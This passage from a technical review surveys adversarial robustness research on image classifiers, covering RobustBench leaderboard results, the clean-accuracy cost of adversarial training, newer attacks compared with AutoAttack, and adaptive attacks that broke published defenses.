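To find images that no longer matched their labels, the researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four participants classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 images, about 7% of the test set, were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the participants chose the same wrong class, as might happen if a picture of a horse now looked like a different animal. The remaining invalid images did not clearly show anything.

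Without the 727 invalid images, the record model's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimated human average rises to 96.46%. However, the researchers looked for invalid images only among images the model had misclassified. Removing images from that group can only raise the model's score, so the 79.49% figure is biased in the model's favor.

The human figures also include mistakes that the attack didn't cause. People's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones, so they must have misclassified more than a tenth of these images before the attack. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and the ones that are hard to recognize could account for a third or more of the gap between 90.46% and perfect accuracy.

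The sample was also very small, with only three people, all from the research team, as Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledged. AutoAttack had designed the changes to fool the network, so the 90.46% doesn't measure how accurate people would be on changes designed to fool them. The study is still good evidence that some images at this budget no longer deserve their original labels, so 100% is the wrong target. But the exact ceiling remains unknown, and the agreement between the two 90% estimates could be a coincidence.

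### CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

On CIFAR-100, Wang's 2023 model still ranked first in an April 2026 copy of RobustBench, with 42.66% robust accuracy. The best result from 2020, by Gowal and colleagues, was 36.88%. Wang's network was again a WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million synthetic images.

Progress on ImageNet was faster and involved a change of architecture. In the results that Croce and colleagues list with their code, the best model from 2020 is a WideResNet-50-2, with 38.14% robust accuracy at the ImageNet budget of 4/255. XCiT-L12, a vision transformer, reached 47.60% in 2022. Swin-L, a transformer that mainly relates nearby parts of an image to each other, reached 59.56% in February 2023, and another version reached 59.68% that December.

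Convolutional networks improved along with transformers. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that scans an image with small filters, as a ResNet does, but its design borrows from transformers. Liu and colleagues trained both types in 2023. The medium-sized transformer Swin-B reached 56.16%, and the similar-sized ConvNeXt-B reached 55.82%.

The training method made a much larger difference. A 2022 Swin-B by Mo and colleagues had reached 38.30%, almost 18 points less than Liu's. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) also found that small changes to training and architecture had a large effect. The most notable change replaced the first layer, which cuts the image into separate patches, with a short series of convolutional layers. Researchers had studied adversarial training much less on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, which may explain why such large improvements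 were still possible.

### The leaderboard in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) used every robust model in RobustBench's four ℓ∞ and ℓ2 tracks. In July 2026 there were 186: 98 for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, 20 for CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, 38 for CIFAR-100 and 30 for ImageNet. The newest dated from 2024. The April copies of the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 ℓ∞ tables had the same numbers of models and no entries from 2025 or 2026, so the organizers apparently added nothing to either table between April and July.

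The CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ table had 63 rows in the 2021 paper and 95 in the copy that Carlini used in 2024, but only 99 in April 2026. These counts include an undefended network. The developers seem to have last changed the project's code around March 2025, although people were still downloading the software about 2,000 times a month that year.

At least one newer result would change the ranking. At the 2025 AAAI conference, Wu and colleagues reported vision transformers with 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 44.07% on CIFAR-100. Both figures are higher than any in the best known column for those tracks, but neither model was on the April 2026 leaderboard. An ordinary vision transformer should meet all three entry rules, so the models may be missing because nobody submitted them or the organizers hadn't processed the submissions.

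These figures come from the developers' own AutoAttack runs, and the organizers haven't checked them. The paper reports a 3.9-point improvement on CIFAR-10 because it compares the model with Peng's 71.07%. The improvement over Bartoldson's 73.71% is about 1.3 points.

Much of the gain came from longer training. The larger transformer reached 72.17% after 2,000 passes through the data and 74.97% after 10,000. If each pass covered 50,000 images, as is usual for CIFAR-10, the longer run used 500 million training samples, as many as Bartoldson's record model. The transformer's small lead therefore suggests that WideResNets may not be the best choice even on small images.

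The top of RobustBench is thus a reliable record of the models that developers submitted up to 2024, but it may no longer show the best published result.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report clean and robust accuracy, but rarely how well a similar model would do without adversarial training. Bunzel tried to make this comparison by subtracting the accuracy of ordinary models from the clean accuracy of each robust model, using several baselines. The table shows the average loss in percentage points.

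| Track | Compared with the best ordinary model | Compared with the same or a related architecture | Compared with exactly the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 12.01 | 7.59 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 7.71 | 3.50 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 29.47 | 17.47 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 17.88 | 8.52 | 8.52 |

The first column overstates the accuracy lost to adversarial training because it compares networks that differ in many other ways. CoCa, the best ordinary ImageNet model in the comparison, was trained on billions of outside images. Bunzel also repeated the comparison without models labeled as using extra data, but the best accuracy was identical on every track, which suggests that the labels were incomplete. His lists of ordinary models came from the website Papers with Code and had only 20 to 22 entries each for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

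The architecture comparisons are fairer but still imperfect. Bunzel found a baseline for 184 of the 186 models, but 94 of these baselines came from a related architecture instead of the same one. For WideResNet-70-16, he used WideResNet-40-8, which has 95.34% clean accuracy. Wang's record model, a WideResNet-70-16 with 93.25%, is 2.1 points below that baseline. It is 6.3 points below the best ordinary model on the list, but only 1.5 points below the undefended network on RobustBench.

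Nearly all the comparisons show a loss of clean accuracy, but averages over seven years of models exaggerate the loss for the best current ones. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, the ten most robust models averaged 93.65% clean accuracy, compared with 87.49% for the whole track. The record models also improved on both measures, with clean accuracy rising by 6.5 points and robust accuracy by almost 30 from Mądry's model to Bartoldson's. More data and larger networks seem to have helped with both. The losses on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet remain much larger.

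Bunzel ranked models by their AutoAttack score rather than by their best known robust accuracy. He therefore named a version of MeanSparse the most robust CIFAR-10 model, at 75.28%, although stronger attacks had already lowered its robust accuracy to 73.10%. Some of his figure captions also don't match his tables. These problems don't affect the clean accuracy of the individual models, which comes directly from RobustBench.

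### Effects on research practice

In 2020, Croce and colleagues said they wanted the leaderboard to identify the most successful ideas for training robust models and speed up progress. It has most clearly changed how researchers report results. According to Bunzel, researchers usually evaluate a new robust model by its clean accuracy and its accuracy under a standard attack such as AutoAttack. Bartoldson and Wu both did this and compared their models with those on RobustBench. This makes results much easier to compare than they were before 2020.

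Researchers also build on one another's models and data. The MeanSparse entries, for example, modify networks from the separate teams of Wang, Peng and Bartoldson. Wu and colleagues used synthetic images from Wang's team and followed most of its training recipe. Bartoldson's team also adopted the recipe. The Model Zoo makes such reuse easier, but researchers could also have shared models and images without a leaderboard.

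Most of the work has stayed close to adversarial training and, on CIFAR-10, to one architecture, WideResNet. The 21 highest entries in the April 2026 table all include some form of it. Bartoldson and colleagues chose WideResNets even though Peng's modified design had done slightly better. They said their reason was that researchers used WideResNets widely for this problem, and cited RobustBench. This is direct evidence that earlier entries influenced a later choice of architecture.

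It is harder to show that the leaderboard caused the wider concentration. Adversarial training was already the most successful approach in 2020, and researchers might have continued with it anyway. The rules alone can't explain why WideResNets dominated CIFAR-10, because the ImageNet track uses the same attack and entry rules and its top places went to transformers and ConvNeXts. The dataset's small size is a more likely reason, since transformers did poorly on CIFAR-10 until researchers trained them with many synthetic images.

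The rise in computation is well documented. An ordinary training step costs about as much as three forward passes through the network. In the recipe that Bartoldson's team used, an adversarial training step costs about 27:

- Ten steps of PGD take 20.
- Processing the clean image for the attack takes one.
- Calculating the final loss and updating the weights takes six.

Each image therefore takes about nine times as much computation as in ordinary training, and the number of images has also grown greatly. Training Llama-7B, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters, took about 4 × 10²² operations by the team's estimation method. The record CIFAR-10 classifier, which sorts small images into ten classes, needed at least a fortieth as many.

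*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) calls this expense an obstacle to scaling, but cites the success of larger datasets on CIFAR-10 and larger models on ImageNet as signs of promise. A leaderboard that ranks models only by accuracy gives developers a reason to keep spending. Still, larger models and datasets were improving results across machine learning in the same years, so RobustBench was probably not the main reason robustness research scaled up.

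High costs may also limit who can compete for the record and how thoroughly they can test their ideas. Bartoldson's team works at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory with its own supercomputers. Wu's team, at Jinan University in China, had access to a large system of Google's AI chips. Even so, limited computing resources led them to test different mixes of real and synthetic images only on their smaller model, trained for half the usual time.

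## Newer attacks compared with AutoAttack, 2021 to 2026

AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples, so any robust accuracy on RobustBench may be too high. Since late 2020, researchers have developed attacks that find some of the examples it misses, usually with much less computation. On models that meet the leaderboard's rules, these attacks typically lower robust accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points or less, although they lower it much more for a few models.

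### Attacking one class at a time

Gowal and colleagues proposed the MultiTargeted attack in 2019, before AutoAttack existed. It is a version of PGD that targets a different wrong class at each restart. For target class t, it takes steps to increase z_t − z_y, the target's logit minus the correct class's logit. The CW loss instead uses whichever wrong class has the highest logit at each step.

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022) thought, in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, that later researchers had overlooked this loss because MultiTargeted sometimes did worse than CW. They attributed those worse results to PGD's limitations. Their Minimum-Margin attack uses the same difference of logits but adjusts its step size much as APGD does.

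In a test with 20 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 48.27% with cross-entropy, 49.13% with the CW loss and 51.36% with the minimum-margin loss. The minimum-margin test attacked each wrong class separately, which presumably took several times as many steps in total, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

Gao and colleagues also tried seven ways of rescaling the logits, including the one in AutoAttack's targeted DLR loss. Leaving the logits unscaled worked best. The Probability Margin Attack instead uses the margin between the two classes' probabilities. Unlike an unscaled difference of logits, this margin can saturate the way cross-entropy does.

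The Minimum-Margin attack saves time by trying only a few of the highest-scoring wrong classes and stopping as soon as one attempt succeeds. On a small CIFAR-10 network, Gao and colleagues reported results comparable to AutoAttack's in 3% of the time taken by its early version with untargeted attacks, and 2% of the time taken by the targeted version that RobustBench uses.

### MALT: choosing better targets

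AutoAttack aims at the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. A class's logit shows how far it is behind the predicted class, but not how quickly a change to the image could close the gap. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, took both into account. Slightly rearranged, their score for a wrong class i is

score(i) = (z_c − z_i) / ‖∇ₓ z_c − ∇ₓ z_i‖,

where c is the class that the model predicts. The numerator is the gap between the logits, and the denominator measures how fast the gap can shrink. FAB estimates a similar distance at every step, but MALT does so only once, on the original image. It works as follows:

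1. Find the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits.
2. Calculate the gradient of each class's logit, and from it the class's score.
3. Sort the classes, putting the lowest scores first.
4. Run 100 iterations of APGD against each of the first nine classes, stopping if one succeeds.

Suppose class A's logit is 2 below the predicted class's and its denominator is 10, while class B's logit is 3 below and its denominator is 30. Their scores are 0.2 and 0.1. AutoAttack would try A first because its logit is higher, but MALT would try B first because its score is lower.

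For a linear classifier under the ℓ2 norm, the class with the lowest score is the one that takes the smallest change to reach. For a neural network, the score only approximates this, because the gradients change as the image changes. Melamed and colleagues found that the gradients of two robust models changed very little in random directions within the budget, but more in the directions an attacker would take. MALT still found useful targets that AutoAttack had not tried. It fooled a model on one ImageNet image by targeting the class with the 18th-highest logit, and on another by targeting the class with the 52nd-highest.

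AutoAttack already targets every wrong class on CIFAR-10, so a better choice of target classes can't help there. The published tests cover CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, both under ℓ∞. In the table, the gain is the reduction in measured robust accuracy, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Model | AutoAttack | MALT | Gain | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-70-16 (Wang, 2023) | 42.67% | 42.66% | 0.01 | 3.9× |
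| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10 (Cui, 2023) | 39.18% | 39.18% | 0 | 3.4× |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10 (Wang, 2023) | 38.83% | 38.79% | 0.04 | 3.4× |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-70-16 (Gowal, 2020) | 36.88% | 36.81% | 0.07 | 3.4× |
| ImageNet | Swin-L (Liu, 2023) | 59.90% | 59.84% | 0.06 | 5.2× |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-L (Liu, 2023) | 58.88% | 58.82% | 0.06 | 5.2× |
| ImageNet | Modified ConvNeXt-L (Singh, 2023) | 57.96% | 57.94% | 0.02 | 4.9× |
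| ImageNet | Swin-B (Liu, 2023) | 56.56% | 56.54% | 0.02 | 5.0× |
| ImageNet | Modified ConvNeXt-B (Singh, 2023) | 56.52% | 56.48% | 0.04 | 5.0× |

MALT succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did, and on only 22 more across all nine models, 12 of them from CIFAR-100. These gains are smaller than the difference between two AutoAttack results for Swin-L, which had a robust accuracy of 59.90% in these tests but 59.56% on the leaderboard. Melamed and colleagues attributed that difference to newer versions of the Python libraries.

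The time saved is much more substantial. Melamed and colleagues count 1,900 passes through the network for MALT on an image that survives the attack, compared with 9,727 for AutoAttack. The saving comes from leaving out APGD-CE, FAB-T and Square Attack, not from choosing better targets. Running only APGD-T would save slightly more, because MALT uses 100 passes to rank the classes. However, leaving out Square Attack also removes the check that exposed the model by Xiao and colleagues.

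RobustBench has accepted some of these results. In the April 2026 copy of its CIFAR-100 table, MALT lowers the top model's robust accuracy from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one image in 10,000, and that of Wang's smaller network from 38.83% to 38.77%. Neither change affected the ranking. The table's "best known" column is incomplete, because it still lists 36.88% for Gowal's model although MALT had lowered that figure to 36.81%.

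### Adaptive Auto Attack: better starting points and fewer wasted steps

Attacks that restart several times usually begin from random points. An earlier method chose these points by giving each class a random weight between −1 and 1, then moving the image in the direction that most increased the weighted sum of the logits. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* reports that the weights that led to successful attacks followed a pattern that differed between models. Raising the correct class's logit at the start even helped against some defenses, which may be a sign of gradient masking.

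Adaptive Auto Attack uses random weights in its first round and records which ones led to adversarial examples. In later rounds, it draws a random weight for the correct class, usually with the sign that worked before. It sets the weight of one other randomly chosen class to 0.8 or −0.8, also based on the earlier successes, and leaves the rest random.

Before each round, the attack also drops the remaining images with the lowest loss, since they seem too hard to attack. The share it drops rises by ten percentage points per round until it reaches 90%, then more slowly to 97%. The images that remain get more steps, from 25 in the first round up to 50. A dropped image counts as robust, so this strategy can miss adversarial examples but can't produce false ones.

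The developers tested the attack on 35 CIFAR-10 models and 12 CIFAR-100 models. It gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on all of them, by 0.1 points on average. The table shows results for six of the CIFAR-10 models. The last column compares total forward and backward passes, which shows the reduction in computation better than either count alone.

| Model | AutoAttack | Adaptive Auto Attack | Gain | Reduction in passes |
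|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, WideResNet-70-16 with extra photographs | 65.88% | 65.78% | 0.10 | 9.6× |
| Carmon and colleagues | 59.53% | 59.42% | 0.11 | 9.6× |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 40.22% | 39.83% | 0.39 | 10.1× |
| Zhang and Wang | 36.62% | 36.31% | 0.31 | 2.3× |
| Zhang and Xu | 36.45% | 36.21% | 0.24 | 2.3× |
| Kim and Wang | 34.22% | 34.00% | 0.22 | 2.3× |

The last three models are among those on which PGD with cross-entropy failed badly in the 2020 re-test. The starting point also mattered much more for these models. In a shorter test on the Zhang and Xu model, robust accuracy was 42.52% with random weights, 40.01% with adaptive weights, and 55.47% with the adaptive weights deliberately reversed. On Carmon's model, the three results were within 0.2 points. The attack is therefore least efficient, and most sensitive to its settings, on the models that are hardest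 to evaluate.

### Searching for combinations of attacks

Croce and Hein chose AutoAttack's four components by hand. *Composite Adversarial Attacks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a genetic algorithm to choose a sequence of attacks. AutoAttack starts each of its attacks separately, but in a composite attack each one starts from the previous one's output image. Between attacks, a projection keeps the total change within the budget.

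The search space for ℓ∞ contains six attacks and the option of doing nothing, each with eight possible strengths and eight possible lengths. There are therefore (7 × 8 × 8)³, or about 90 million, possible sequences of three. The genetic algorithm mixes and mutates promising sequences, favoring those that fool the model often and need few gradient calculations. Mao and colleagues claimed that the resulting attack was six times faster than AutoAttack.

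A later comparison covered 13 RobustBench models, using a separate attack sequence that the search had produced for each. The composite attack gave lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on seven models, the same on four and slightly higher on two. Its largest reduction relative to AutoAttack was 0.15 points. This is a small improvement given that using a different attack for each model means giving up a common test.

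The comparison comes from Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*. Their method, AutoAE, keeps the attacks separate, as AutoAttack does, and builds the set one attack at a time:

1. Collect candidate attacks. For ℓ∞ these were APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with DLR, FAB, an attack with the CW loss, and MultiTargeted, each with eight possible numbers of iterations.
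2. Run every candidate against one ordinary adversarially trained model on 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and record which images it breaks.
3. For each candidate, count the images that it breaks and the current set doesn't, and divide by its number of iterations.
4. Add the candidate with the highest result.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no candidate breaks a new image, or until the next one would take the total above 1,000 iterations.
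6. If the set contains two runs of the same attack, keep only the longer one.

Suppose one candidate attack breaks 1,600 images in 32 iterations and another breaks 1,890 in 63. The first breaks 50 images per iteration and the second only 30, so AutoAE adds the first. If 1,575 of the second attack's images were already broken, it would add only 315 new ones, or five per iteration, and AutoAE would use that figure to compare it with every other candidate.

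The set is mathematically guaranteed to break at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as many images as the best possible set could break with the same number of iterations. This holds because the number of new images an attack breaks can't increase as the set grows. But the guarantee applies only to the candidate attacks, images and model used to build the set, so an experiment is needed to measure how well the set works on other defenses.

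The ℓ∞ search ran for seven rounds and ended with four attacks, and the ℓ2 search ended with three. Liu and colleagues then applied these sets unchanged to 45 leading RobustBench models. The median gain over AutoAttack was 0.04 points, and 11 of the 15 ℓ2 results were identical to AutoAttack's. The table includes the largest exceptions.

| Track | Model | AutoAttack | AutoAE | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
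| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | Rebuffi and colleagues, WideResNet-70-16 | 66.58% | 66.53% | 0.05 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | Carmon and colleagues | 59.53% | 59.38% | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | Zhang and colleagues (2021) | 59.64% | 59.18% | 0.46 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | Rice and colleagues | 67.68% | 64.40% | 3.28 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | Gowal and colleagues | 36.88% | 36.86% | 0.02 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | Salman and colleagues, best model | 38.14% | 37.96% | 0.18 |
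| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | Wong and colleagues | 26.24% | 24.80% | 1.44 |

Liu and colleagues didn't report running times for individual models, so there is no matching column for time. They allowed at most 1,000 iterations, compared with 1,900 for AutoAttack's three gradient attacks plus 5,000 queries for Square Attack. Building a set took about half as many GPU hours as searching for a composite attack.

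All five ImageNet gains were at least 0.18 points, well above the typical gain on CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues took the AutoAttack figures from the leaderboard instead of rerunning the attack, so different software versions could account for a few tenths of a point. Version differences are unlikely to have caused the drops of 1.44 and 3.28 points, which Liu and colleagues do not explain.

Liu and colleagues also built a set of attacks specifically for Rebuffi's model, combining MultiTargeted, APGD with cross-entropy, the CW attack and FAB, and reported that it left only 46.3% robust accuracy. Their general set had left 66.53%, and the April 2026 leaderboard still listed 66.56%. A 20-point drop from recombining standard attacks would be one of the most important results in the field, so until someone reproduces it, an error seems more likely.

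### AttackBench: testing the attacks themselves

Researchers who propose an attack choose the models, competing software and amount of computation for the comparison, just as developers of defenses once chose their own tests. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks under common rules, using five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, some robust and some not. Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes per image, about a fifth of what AutoAttack may use. The software counts the passes and saves the smallest successful change to the image, even if the attack later moves away from it.

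AttackBench measures performance over a range of budgets instead of at a single ε. For each attack, it plots robust accuracy as ε increases, so a stronger attack has a smaller area under its curve. It also draws a "best" curve by taking the smallest change that any of the attacks found for each image. If ρ is the model's clean accuracy and ε₀ is the budget at which the best curve reaches zero, then

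optimality = (ρε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρε₀ − area under the best curve).

For example, if clean accuracy is 90% and ε₀ is 0.1, ρε₀ is 0.09. If the area under the best curve is 0.03 and the area under an attack's curve is 0.036, the attack's optimality is (0.09 − 0.036)/(0.09 − 0.03), or 90%. An attack that never succeeds within ε₀ scores zero. An attack's final score for a dataset is its average optimality over the models. A score of 100% would mean only that no other attack in the benchmark found smaller changes.

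In AttackBench, the targeted version of APGD ranked first under ℓ∞ on both datasets, scoring 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. This supports Croce and Hein's choice of APGD as the core of AutoAttack. No attack reached 100% under any norm, which supports their decision to combine several. AttackBench did not cover Square Attack or other gradient-free methods, and it ranked attacks individually, so it doesn't show whether AutoAttack as a whole is better than competing attacks.

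Results often differed more between implementations of the same attack than between attacks. The table gives the optimality of untargeted APGD in its original code and in two software libraries, ART and AdvLib.

| Dataset and norm | Higher score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 97.5% (original) | 77.5% (ART) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | 90.9% (original) | 25.6% (ART) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 97.0% (AdvLib) | 39.1% (original) |
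| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 95.9% (AdvLib) | 36.2% (original) |

Cinà and colleagues traced ART's low ℓ1 score to its default of five restarts, compared with one in the original code. The restarts used up the passes AttackBench allowed before the attack could try smaller budgets. The low score is therefore partly an effect of that limit, since extra restarts normally make an attack stronger. For ImageNet, they noted that the original code used cross-entropy by default and AdvLib used DLR. The choice of loss may not fully explain the difference there, because the two implementations had performed similarly on CIFAR-10. They also found programming errors that made some attacks crash.

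*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) restates these findings without new measurements and warns practitioners to check an attack library before relying on it. For RobustBench, using the same code therefore matters as much as using the same attack.

### Why AutoAttack is still the standard

Croce and colleagues promised that RobustBench would adopt a new attack if it was consistently better than AutoAttack with a similar amount of computation. Adaptive Auto Attack seems to have met that condition on the 47 models its developers tested, and MALT met it on most of a smaller group. RobustBench still uses AutoAttack.

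The main argument for keeping AutoAttack as the standard is that scores stay comparable. Papers since 2020 have reported AutoAttack scores, which would look slightly too high next to scores from a new standard attack. To correct this, the organizers would have to retest every model, and they could do so only where they still had the weights. Most scores would fall by less than a tenth of a point, and few ranks would change. The organizers can already record stronger results in the "best known" column without changing the standard test.

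Some of the newer attacks would also be awkward to use as standards. AutoAttack treats each image separately, but Adaptive Auto Attack uses information from its successful attacks on other images and stops attacking the hardest ones, so the result for an image can depend on which others are in the test set. AutoAE's set of attacks depends on the model and candidate attacks used to build it, and someone would have to decide when to rebuild it. MALT is simpler, but it uses only one kind of attack.

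An attack's speed matters more during development than for a final score. Gao and colleagues gave the example of testing a network after every pass through the training data to find its most robust version. On their CIFAR-10 network, AutoAttack took about 100 times as long as 20 steps of PGD, which makes such frequent testing impractical. A faster attack is better for this, and the developer can still run AutoAttack on the finished model.

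### How far the small gaps can be generalized

The newer attacks are good evidence that AutoAttack's scores for ordinary adversarially trained networks are close to the best that current gradient attacks can achieve. They are weaker evidence of the networks' true robust accuracy, because the attacks are closely related and may all miss the same adversarial examples. MALT runs APGD, AutoAE's candidates include versions of three of AutoAttack's four attacks, and Adaptive Auto Attack is a form of PGD.

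The results also provide little evidence about other kinds of defense, because most of the models in these comparisons came from the top of RobustBench, where adversarial training dominates. The second model in the CIFAR-100 table, MeanSparse, adds an extra operation to Wang's leading network. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 44.78%, which would have put it first. According to RobustBench, APGD combined with BPDA lowered that to 42.25%, below the accuracy of Wang's original network. This drop of 2.53 points is about 250 times what MALT achieved on the original network, and it came from adapting the attack to the added operation. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* argued in 2020 that nobody could automate this kind of adaptation, and none of the newer general-purpose attacks attempts it.

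## Defenses that need an attack designed for them

AutoAttack runs on almost any image classifier, but its result is reliable only if the model's gradients point towards mistakes and the model always gives the same answer for the same image. AutoAttack also counts any wrong label as a success, which may not be enough if the defense can reject suspicious images. A defense that violates these conditions may withstand AutoAttack without being robust. The tester then has to find out which part of the defense interferes with the attack and adapt the attack to it. RobustBench's entry rules exclude many such defenses, but researchers keep proposing them.

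### Thirteen defenses and their attacks

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses from ICLR and two other leading conferences. The developers of twelve confirmed the results, and the thirteenth team didn't reply. By early 2020 nearly all new defenses came with an adaptive test, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017, but these tests hadn't made robustness claims reliable. Tramèr and colleagues chose the defenses to show a variety of ideas, so the study doesn't measure how often defenses fail.

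One of the thirteen defenses, by Roth and colleagues, detects adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. It adds random noise to the image and checks how much the logits change. Ordinary attacks produce images that fail this check. PGD makes the classifier unusually confident in the wrong class, and attacks like FAB produce images too close to the decision boundary to withstand the noise.

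Tramèr and colleagues therefore gave the attack a different goal. They took an ordinary image x_t from another class and searched for an allowed change that minimized

‖z(x + δ) − z(x_t)‖²,

where z is the list of logits. The attacked image then produces nearly the same logits as an ordinary one, so its confidence looks normal. They also used EOT to average over the detector's noise. Roth and colleagues had claimed that their method detected 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. It detected none of the new ones, and the classifier mislabeled all of them. There is no AutoAttack figure to compare, because AutoAttack has no way of taking a detector into account.

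The defense by Xiao and colleagues, which keeps only the largest values in each layer, makes gradients unreliable instead. When Tramèr and colleagues plotted the difference between the top logits near an image, they found flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, even for changes of less than 0.1%. The gradient describes only the current stretch, so they estimated the average slope over a wider area, using 20,000 random points around the image at each of 100 steps. This reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained network from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16% at 8/255. AutoAttack had left another network with the same defense at 18.50% accuracy.

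Part of that difference may come from the networks. The adaptive attack also used far more computation, about two million evaluations per image compared with fewer than 10,000 passes for AutoAttack. The improvement therefore should not be credited entirely to better design.

Attacks can also fail because improving their loss doesn't necessarily cause a misclassification. A defense by Yin and colleagues gives each class its own detector, chooses the class with the highest detector score, and rejects the image if that score is too low. Their own attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. If the correct class scores 5 and the best wrong class scores 2, a change that adds 4 to both raises the attack's objective from 2 to 6, but the classifier still chooses the correct class, which now scores 9.

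Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong class in turn and increased its lead over all the others. With the rejection threshold set to reject 5% of clean images, robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from 55% to 37%. They had expected this defense to withstand attack because its design was simple and its developers seemed to have done everything right.

### The case against a standard recipe

Tramèr and colleagues built these attacks from existing techniques, and the attacks were usually simpler than the developers' own. But no single technique would have worked on every defense, so they thought this work couldn't be automated. They also warned researchers against reusing even their adaptive attacks as templates. Several of the developers had made this mistake by copying an attack that had broken an earlier defense.

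They summarized the argument in an informal "no-free-lunch theorem": for any attack, someone can build a non-robust defense that stops it. For example, a developer could round an ordinary network's logits to a very fine grid. The predictions would hardly change, but the gradients would be zero or undefined, so a simple gradient attack would fail. An attacker could still estimate the original network's gradients by comparing outputs for slightly different images.

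AutoAttack had been run on four of the thirteen defenses. According to Tramèr and colleagues, it only partly succeeded on two that their own attacks broke completely. But AutoAttack may have been stronger than their attack on ME-Net. Their attack left the adversarially trained version with 32% accuracy, while the randomized version of AutoAttack had left 26.3% in the 2020 re-test. An attack designed by experts therefore isn't necessarily the strongest available, although the two teams may have used different versions of ME-Net.

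The theorem shows only that every fixed attack fails on some possible defense, which may not be one that people usually build. On ordinary adversarially trained networks, newer attacks have rarely improved on AutoAttack by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

### Optimization at test time

After training, an ordinary network processes every image in the same way. Some defenses instead adjust the image or the network's internal values for each new input, often by running gradient descent before they give an answer. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-tested nine of these defenses on CIFAR-10 in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. The table gives robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 under ℓ∞, except for Chen's defense, where ε was 2/255. The last column shows how many times longer each defense takes to classify an image than the underlying network alone.

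| Defense | Reported | Re-test | Underlying network alone | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Chen and colleagues | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Wu and colleagues (2021) | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Alfarra and colleagues | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Shi and colleagues | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Qian and colleagues | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
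| Hwang and colleagues | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Mao and colleagues (2021) | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Yoon and colleagues | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

All nine figures fell, by between about 5 and 52 points. Five of the defenses started from a network that was already robust, but none made it more robust and four made it slightly less so. Yoon's defense had the most promising result, raising an undefended network's robust accuracy from zero to 33.7%, but ordinary adversarial training does better without slowing down the classifier.

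The tests for Kang, Wu, Hwang and Yoon used 1,000 images, and a difference of one or two points between separate samples of that size could easily be chance. The small losses relative to the underlying network are so less certain than the large drops from the reported figures. For Chen's defense, Croce and colleagues had to train their own network, on which the original kind of attack gave 34.5% instead of the published 50%.

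The usual attack needs changing for Shi's defense, which cleans the image in a series of steps, choosing the version on which the network's answers agree best across different augmentations. BPDA would normally treat this process as if it returned the image unchanged, and use only the gradient at the final cleaned image. Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients over the intermediate images as well, so that the attack pushed all of them towards a mistake. With 1,000 iterations, this attack reduced robust accuracy to 3.7%.

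Alfarra's defense changes each image to make the network more confident in the answer it has already chosen. This rarely changes the answer, so it can correct few mistakes, but it can disrupt attacks that rely on gradients or scores, including Square Attack. Croce and colleagues used RayS, which sees only the predicted class, with 10,000 queries per image. Accuracy under this attack was 66.6% both with and without the defense. Adversarial examples that APGD made on the underlying network reduced accuracy further, to 63.7%.

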